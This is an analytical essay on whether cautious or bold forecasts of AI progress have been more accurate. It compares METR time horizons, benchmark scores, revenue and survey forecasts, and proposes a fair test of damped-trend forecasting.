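The loop also depends on how well AI handles the parts of research that no program can score. In one new test that Newsroom America describes, METR asked models to design evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Choosing a research direction is similar work, and it is hard to train for because its results may take months to appear. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

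Naam argues that time horizons are growing much more slowly inside AI companies than on METR's tasks. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal time horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than time horizons extrapolated from the capability index. By September 1, the leading model's extrapolated time horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes.

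The comparison has weaknesses, some of which Naam discusses. The extrapolated figures are not METR's own measurements, and Anthropic's models may be well ahead of OpenAI's. Some of the internal tasks may also be impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect model would have no 80% time horizon. Four months is also a short period for estimating a growth rate, since even METR's fits to one or two years have moved so much.

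## Have cautious or bold forecasts of AI progress been more accurate?

Since early 2025, bold forecasts of AI progress have mostly been more accurate than cautious ones on benchmarks and revenue, although the boldest forecasts for 2025 predicted faster progress than occurred. Few forecasters choose a value for the damping parameter φ, but many expect recent growth to slow, which amounts to damping the trend by judgment.

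### Halfway between two trends

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster growth since 2024 would last or fall back to the older rate. His forecasts often lay halfway between the two trends, and progress followed the faster one.

Forecasting halfway between the older and newer trends was a reasonable hedge. If time horizons double every 7 months on the older trend and every 4 months on the newer one, they grow 5.9-fold or 22.6-fold over 18 months. The halfway point on a log scale is 11.6-fold. That forecast is off by a factor of about 2 whichever trend continues, while picking the wrong trend gives an error of a factor of 3.8.

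Todd's largest misses were on benchmarks. His forecasts for the end of 2026 on two of them were bolder than most, but still too low. In August 2025 he forecast a best score of 32% at the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems, and 97% in 2030. The score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025.

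Todd attributes part of this to not having fully appreciated that, on a log scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who thinks in percentage points can therefore make a cautious forecast without deciding to damp the trend.

### Superforecasters, experts and company leaders

Superforecasters are people with exceptional records of forecasting short-term questions, mostly about world politics. In a 2022 tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about future risks and technologies. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

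| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts did better on the AI questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered energy and weapons. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median forecast was more accurate than individual ones, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend formula. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events, which suit simple formulas.

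The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of its regular AI panel from April and May 2026, when the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd, who is on the panel, had forecast 6 hours, close to what a doubling every four months would give.

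The experts' answers resemble a damped trend. Their median forecast of 3.4 hours by December required a doubling about every seven months, METR's original rate, but their median date for reaching 8 hours was 2030. If the time horizon had been doubling every four months, a damped trend on a log scale with a monthly φ of 0.9 would reach 3.7 hours at the end of 2026 and level off at about 7 hours. The two medians come from separate questions, so individual experts may not have had such a curve in mind.

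Todd judges that, for the most part, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and just slightly. Advances they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher. By September 2026 it had settled five predictions and counted four as missed, including Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site selects the loudest public predictions, which are unlikely to be typical.

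Almost everyone underestimated progress in mathematics. According to Todd, a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd himself gave 7% by the end of 2027. He writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. But these forecasts provide little evidence about damping, because AI had never solved such a problem and there was no trend to extend.

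### The 24-hour forecast

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The 24-hour median was slightly above the older trend and well below the roughly 37 hours that a doubling every four months would have given.

By March 5, after METR estimated a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least some of the time and four of those reliably. She now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it. She also expected long projects to divide into shorter pieces that many AI agents could share, which might make time horizons rise sharply.

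METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is much closer to her January forecast than to her March guess. Taken at face value, it is 13% above the January median of 24 hours and about a quarter of the March guess of 100 hours. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks since those forecasts. Applying ErnestScribbler's 2.3-fold margin for errors in human task times to the 27 hours gives a range of 12 to 62 hours, which includes the January median but not the March guess.

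The reversal shows how much a single new model can distort a trend. The time horizon rose from 5 hours to 12 in two and a half months, a doubling every two months. It then doubled only about once between February, when it was 12 hours, and November, when it was 27. Smoothing with a moderate α, which is a separate safeguard from damping, would have treated part of February's jump as noise and raised the estimated level by less.

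The same January forecasts put the Epoch Capabilities Index at 169 by the end of the year, extending a straight line from 154 at 15.5 points a year. The index had already reached 174 by November 11. The forecaster was therefore too cautious on this index, though nearly right on the other measure using a slightly raised version of the older trend.

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, written early in 2026, predicted that growth in time horizons would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning would by then take up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. METR's estimates show no clear slowdown so far, but the predicted period runs through 2027.

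### A survey of forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI and two other organizations scored forecasts that 421 people made at the start of 2025 about where AI would stand at the end of the year. Half of these people expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, so the group was bolder than most.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
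| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |

On RE-Bench, the supplied starting code scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1. The starting scores for RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath include o3's results, which OpenAI announced while people were still submitting forecasts.

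The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Some respondents correctly reasoned that companies were working hard on SWE-bench and that scores usually climb fast until they near the maximum, but scores still fell short of the forecast 88%. In Epoch AI's own runs, all the tested models together had solved only 87% of the problems, so a single model would have had to solve slightly more than all of them combined to reach the forecast.

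On Cybench, some respondents didn't extend the existing trend at all. They cited the difficulty of the tasks, or expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

The o3 announcement moved the median FrontierMath forecast from about 30% below the eventual result to about 10% above it. The jump in scores from 2% to o3's 24% within weeks also makes the trend hard to define. Extending 2025's gain by another year on the logit scale gives 60% for the end of 2026 if the gain is measured from 24%, and 96% if it is measured from 2%.

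Respondents underestimated revenue by far more than they did any benchmark. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year, but the total was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The correct figure was $6.4 billion, but even tripling that, at the upper end of the growth many assumed, would have given only $19.2 billion. Even undamped extrapolation was too cautious for revenue, because growth had sped up to 4.8-fold.

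People who expected human-level machines after 2030 predicted benchmark results one year ahead slightly more accurately than those who expected them sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their long-term forecasts were therefore little help in judging how accurate their short-term ones would be.

### Forecasts that proved too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within about two years. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months in reality.

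The AI 2027 scenario had coding agents scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* puts the best actual scores at 80% in August and 82% in late September. The gap in time horizons was larger. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, and another commenter pointed out that the scenario's faster curve reached four hours by the end of 2025. The record in April 2026 was 1.5 hours.

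AI progress has since caught up with parts of the scenario. Todd puts the overall pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's, but notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, conclude from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI's speedup of AI research is now five months ahead of the scenario. They helped write *AI 2027*, and their conclusion depends on METR's rough guess about how much of the speedup comes from AI.

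In an earlier tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting website, forecasters erred in both directions. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analyzed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress and overestimated growth in computing hardware and in the number of research papers. Their errors showed no overall bias across the questions analyzed.

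The compute questions in that tournament covered the performance of graphics chips per dollar and the combined power of the world's top 500 supercomputers, many of which do little AI work. They didn't cover training compute. Prieto attributes the biggest misses to a temporary rise in chip prices, caused by pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners.

Bold forecasts of training compute itself have done better. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, credits the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo with predicting in 2021 that the largest training run of 2024 would take around 5 × 10²⁵ operations. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) considers another bold forecast on track, that computing power would grow about 3.2-fold a year and better algorithms would add as much again.

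### How many separate tests are these?

Many of these results reflect the same event. Reasoning models sped up progress from late 2024, which made cautious forecasts of mathematics, programming and time horizons all wrong. If progress had instead returned to its older rate, these forecasts would all have looked accurate.

Forecasts from earlier periods don't show the same consistent caution. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews a survey, taken years before ChatGPT, in which 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. It judges their overall expectations "just right". Prieto also found no bias in forecasts on 34 Metaculus questions from 2019 and 2020.

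A simple formula shows how much a shared cause reduces the evidence. Suppose damping's advantage over a straight line has the same correlation ρ between any two of *n* series. The average across them is then only as reliable as an average of

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent series. With ρ = 0.5, twenty AI series are worth 1.9 independent ones, and no number of additional series could raise that above 2. The M3-competition had 3,003 series from many industries and countries. Even if their correlation was 0.01, they were worth about 97 independent series. Both correlations are only illustrative, but they show why another ten benchmarks from 2026 would add much less evidence than results from a different period.

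The questions also favor work that software can score, so a forecast can underestimate progress on benchmarks while overestimating it on ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest capability index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Naam calculates that *AI 2027* implies 80% time horizons 111 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its internal research.

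Political forecasts are even harder because they often have no trend to extend. Nardo notes that *AI 2027* predicted China would centralize its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but the laboratories still compete independently.

### A fair test of damping

A fair test would compare forecasts that start from the same level and estimated growth rate, on the same scale, and differ only in how they treat the trend. One would leave the trend undamped, one would damp it with a yearly φ of 0.9, one would fit φ to the data, and one would let growth accelerate. The test would compare these with the naive forecast, a driver-based forecast and the median forecast of an expert panel.

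The organizers would publish the list of series before the first forecast. The list should include training compute, electricity use, revenue, capability indexes, time horizons, and work that people have to judge. A series that stalls would stay in the test. For benchmarks, the organizers would forecast the logit of the score and stop once the score reaches a level set in advance, such as 90%, because errors in the answer key matter too much above that level.

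They would also fix the forecast origins, for example the first day of every quarter from January 2027 to the end of 2030, so that nobody could choose to start just before or after a jump like o3's. The sixteen origins would provide fewer than sixteen independent tests, because forecasts several years ahead from neighboring quarters cover almost the same period.

Testing on past data would be quicker but less convincing. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that studies of AI forecasters often leak information when they use questions whose answers are already known. Anyone choosing series and curves today has the same problem, because they already know that reasoning models arrived in 2024.

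Evaluators should keep the tasks behind each series the same, so that a constant error in human times cancels out of the growth. If the tasks must change, evaluators should run several models on both the old and new tasks to link them.

Errors should be scored on a log scale, and both the mean and the median reported, because damping may prevent a few huge misses while making typical forecasts slightly worse. The test also has to run long enough for the methods' forecasts to diverge. The table shows how many times larger an undamped forecast is than a damped one for a series growing tenfold a year.

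| Undamped ÷ damped | 1 year ahead | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0.9 applied yearly | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 8.0 |
| φ = 0.9 applied monthly | 2.9 | 20 | 185 | 1,800 |

Estimates of the best models' time horizons are often uncertain by a factor of 2 or more. A test that began in January 2027 could therefore show by early 2029 whether heavy monthly damping was accurate, but distinguishing a yearly φ of 0.9 from a straight line would probably take until 2030 or 2031.
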